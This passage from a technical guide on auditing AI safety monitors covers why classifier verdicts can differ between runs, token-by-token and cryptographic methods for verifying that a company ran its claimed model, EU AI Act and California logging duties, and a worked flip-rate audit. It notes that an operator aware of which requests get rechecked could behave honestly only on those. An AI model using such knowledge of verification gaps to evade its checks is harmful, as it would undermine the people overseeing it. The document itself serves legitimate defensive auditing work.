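- the exact weights, in the number format the company deployed
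- how the company split the model across GPUs
- the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at each pass through the model

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per pass. If the server processes new prompts and generates text in the same pass, the record also needs the lengths of the texts. The content of the other texts in the batch made no difference in Cankaya's tests. Kasa and colleagues found that it did on servers with a dynamic 8-bit scale, so five items would not be enough there.

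The auditor doesn't need the same GPUs. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of four NVIDIA GPU models. In tests on parts of Qwen3-4B, its results matched the GPUs' to the last bit. The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Most leading models are of this type.

Some kernels for models with integer weights let GPU threads race to add to a shared total, so recording the conditions of a run doesn't make its results repeatable. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 4 of 20 repeated runs of a fixed model on a fixed input produced different tokens. An auditor should therefore repeat a few runs before treating a mismatch as evidence of a false record.

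Recomputing a random sample is enough to detect widespread misreporting. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 recomputations have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, by the same formula as for repeated attempts to get past a monitor. By Cankaya's estimates, imitating that many GPU runs of a large model would take roughly 30 server processors a day. But if a company falsified a single record out of a million, the same sample has only a 0.3% chance of including it, so an auditor checking one disputed decision has to recompute that decision.

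### How much honest runs differ

Without the batch sizes, an auditor has to compare results that may differ even when nothing is wrong. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues measured such variation by sending one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same random seed. They merged the answers into a tree that branches wherever two answers with the same beginning continue differently. About 95% of the points in the tree had one continuation, about 5% had two and 0.2% had more. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own server, 99.8% of the points had only one.

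These figures come from a single prompt, and they count the places where answers split, not how many answers took each branch. *MarginGate* (2026) found that changing the batch changed 0.36% to 0.59% of Llama-3.2-1B's tokens, depending on the task, counting tokens only up to the first difference. At a rate of 0.45%, half of all texts would differ somewhere within about 154 tokens. The earlier example of a reviewing model assumed a rate of 1 in 10,000, which is far too low for a model like this one.

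Servers often speed up generation by letting a fast method propose several tokens, which the main model then checks together. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) found that checking four tokens at a time changed 32% of outputs within 64 tokens and 60% within 128, even without random sampling. An auditor who regenerates a whole answer and compares the two texts would therefore flag many honest servers.

### Checking the model token by token

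Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, avoid this problem by never letting the two texts diverge. Their main method works as follows:

1. The company records the prompt, the output and the random seed.
2. The auditor feeds the prompt and the recorded output through a trusted copy of the model in one pass. This gives the model's raw scores at every position, each based on the recorded text up to that point.
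3. The auditor uses the seed to recreate the random number that the sampling software added to each token's score. The software picks the token with the highest total.
4. If the auditor's top token t′ differs from the recorded token t, the auditor calculates how far behind the recorded token was.

With ℓ for a token's raw score, g for its random number and T for the temperature, the gap is

gap = (ℓ(t′) + T × g(t′)) − (ℓ(t) + T × g(t))

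Rounding could easily produce a gap of 0.01, but probably not a gap of 3. The auditor caps very large gaps, then averages all the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

For two models with 8 billion parameters, about 99% of tokens matched in honest runs. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the share ranged from 95% to nearly 100%, depending on the hardware and software. The table shows how well the method detected four deviations in that model. Each figure is the probability that a batch of tokens from the altered system has a higher average gap than an honest batch, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

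| Deviation | 1 token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights cut to 4 bits | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored attention data cut to 8 bits | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The results are worse when the auditor can tolerate few false alarms. The figure for 8-bit attention data and 1,000 tokens falls from 0.98 to 0.72 when it covers only false-alarm rates below 1%. The honest runs came from more than one type of GPU, which made small deviations hard to see. When the auditor used the same setup as the company, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change.

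The table suggests that a reviewing model that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning would provide enough evidence in one decision to reveal 4-bit weights, although Karvonen and colleagues did not test safety monitors. A classifier that answers with a single token would provide almost no evidence per decision, so the auditor would have to pool about a thousand decisions. The pooled decisions could show that the company generally ran the claimed classifier, but not that it used it for a particular message.

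The second method needs far fewer tokens. The server saves a short fingerprint of the model's activations, and the auditor recomputes the fingerprint and measures the distance between the two results. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly. The fingerprint proves only that the model could have processed the text, because a company could write any text and compute the fingerprint afterwards. This limitation matters less for a classifier, because its input comes from elsewhere.

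Both methods require the model's weights, so for a proprietary monitor only the company or someone it trusts can use them. They also detect a difference without identifying its cause. When Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B, two of the high scores probably came largely from an older prompt template.

The checks can also find faults that a company doesn't know about. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that stopped the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. Rinberg and colleagues propose that companies log every input, output and seed, and have an isolated server recheck a random sample. The choice of sample must be secret, or someone who controls the main server could make it behave correctly only on the requests that will be rechecked.

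### Proofs for auditors without the weights

A cryptographic proof can show that a computation was correct without revealing the weights, but it is slow to produce. In *Seal, Then Sample*, one run of Llama-2-70B and its proof took about 13.9 hours, even though the proof covered only 5 of 163 parts of the computation. Checking the proof took 46 seconds.

In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) reduce the overhead by proving only a few requests and accepting small numerical differences. The company first publishes a hash of its full-precision model. Its server saves the raw scores behind every answer and sends the user a hash of them. The auditor poses as an ordinary user and asks for proof after receiving the answer. Protected hardware then recomputes the answer at full precision and reports the total variation (defined earlier) between the saved and recomputed scores.

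For Llama-3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens in honest runs, 1.7% with 8-bit numbers, and 11% when the researchers substituted the 8-billion-parameter version. They set the alarm so that its estimated false-alarm rate was below 1 in 100,000 requests. At that setting, it caught 42% to 99% of requests answered by a substituted model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those answered with 8-bit numbers. They estimated the false-alarm rate with a statistical model because the few thousand honest requests they tested produced no false alarms.

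A low detection rate per request is enough to catch a company that cheats often. If it uses 8-bit numbers for a tenth of requests and each such request has a 1% chance of detection, auditing about 3,000 requests gives a 95% chance of catching it. Saving the scores reduced throughput by at most 1%, but each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer. The method assumes that a company cheats on at least 10% of requests to save money, so it would not catch one that altered a few embarrassing records.

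Other methods use only what a customer can see. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies a model from how often it gives each one-word answer to an everyday question. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) examines the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services display. Neither suits a safety monitor well, because users usually see only whether it blocked them.

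### What the law requires

The main logging rules in the EU's AI Act are in three articles on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure. A chatbot's safety monitor is not listed as high-risk, but the rules could cover a monitor that is part of a high-risk system.

- Article 12 requires that the system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the time of each use and the input that led to a match.
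- Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, such as data protection law, say otherwise.
- Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system, and requires them to tell the provider about serious incidents immediately.

None of these articles mentions raw scores, late replies or batch sizes. A log with only the time and the verdict might satisfy them, although a regulator could argue that it doesn't give the level of traceability that Article 12 requires.

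Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, within 10 if someone has died, and within 2 for widespread violations or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate. Before it tells the authorities, it may not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Rerunning a message on the live system could break this rule if it overwrote a saved verdict. The rule is less clear about emergency repairs, which is another reason to copy everything first.

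The logging rules do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus package postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems start on the later dates. Its duties will therefore probably have little effect before then.

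Article 55 already requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

**California's SB 53**, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These incidents include injury caused by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk such as help with a biological weapon. A wrongly allowed message would rarely qualify on its own. The report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description, but decision logs are not required.

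None of these provisions requires a company to be able to reproduce a verdict. The closest is Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to perform consistently in accuracy and robustness. A system that is 98% accurate in every run could meet that standard even if it misjudged different messages each time.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic published terms for outside evaluators who work inside the company, and OpenAI published its own in November. Such evaluators could run checks that an ordinary auditor can't, especially checks that require access to a monitor's weights.

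General access to staff and models lets an evaluator rerun messages and measure a flip rate, but explaining a past verdict requires the event records from that day. An evaluator negotiating access should therefore ask specifically for the decision logs, including raw scores and late replies, and for a promise to keep them until the audit ends.

### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor picks 2,000 messages at random from the invented system's traffic. The company runs them all twice on its live servers, with saved verdicts switched off and no deliberate changes between the runs. Twelve verdicts differ, 9 of them changing from block to allow and 3 from allow to block.

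The flip rate f is 12 ÷ 2,000, or 0.6%. The simple interval used earlier is unreliable with so few flips, so the auditor uses the Wilson interval. With N cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

(f + z² ÷ 2N ± z × √(f(1 − f) ÷ N + z² ÷ 4N²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ N)

This gives a disagreement rate of 0.34% to 1.05%. If the service processed a typical day's million messages twice, about 3,400 to 10,500 verdicts would differ. This assumes that conditions during the test, including server load, were typical.

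The second run blocked six fewer messages than the first, a change of only 0.3 percentage points. If conditions were the same in both runs, flips in both directions are equally likely, so a clearly uneven split would mean that something had changed, such as the load or a policy version. The 9-to-3 split is only weak evidence that the system is becoming more lenient, because 12 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 15% of the time. If the true split were 75 to 25, the auditor would need about 30 flips for a good chance of detecting it, which means testing about 5,000 messages.

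Twelve flips also means that more than 12 messages have unstable verdicts, because two runs of the same message have at most a one-half chance of differing. The 12 flips could come from about 24 messages that the system blocks half the time, or from about 300 that it blocks 98% of the time, like the phone question with its 2% rate of missed deadlines. The flip rate is the same in both cases, but the first suggests scores close to a threshold and the second suggests late replies.

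The auditor should therefore next request the event records from both runs of the 12 messages, 24 in all, with a decision replay of each. The auditor should also ask for the records of 100 messages whose verdicts didn't change. If late replies are just as common in those records, they probably don't explain the flips.

| What the two records show | What to ask for next |
|---|---|
| A reply missed its deadline in one run | Missed deadlines for each tier, hour by hour |
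| A score fell on different sides of a threshold | Repeated runs in both recorded serving contexts |
| The tiers used different policy versions | The times at which each server received the update |
| The replay doesn't return the recorded verdict | The code version and any inputs missing from the record |

Someone also has to read the 12 messages, because a changed verdict doesn't show which run was right. If all 9 that changed from block to allow are harmless, the first run had 9 false alarms. If they are requests for help with a weapon, the company should fix the cause before the auditor runs a larger test.
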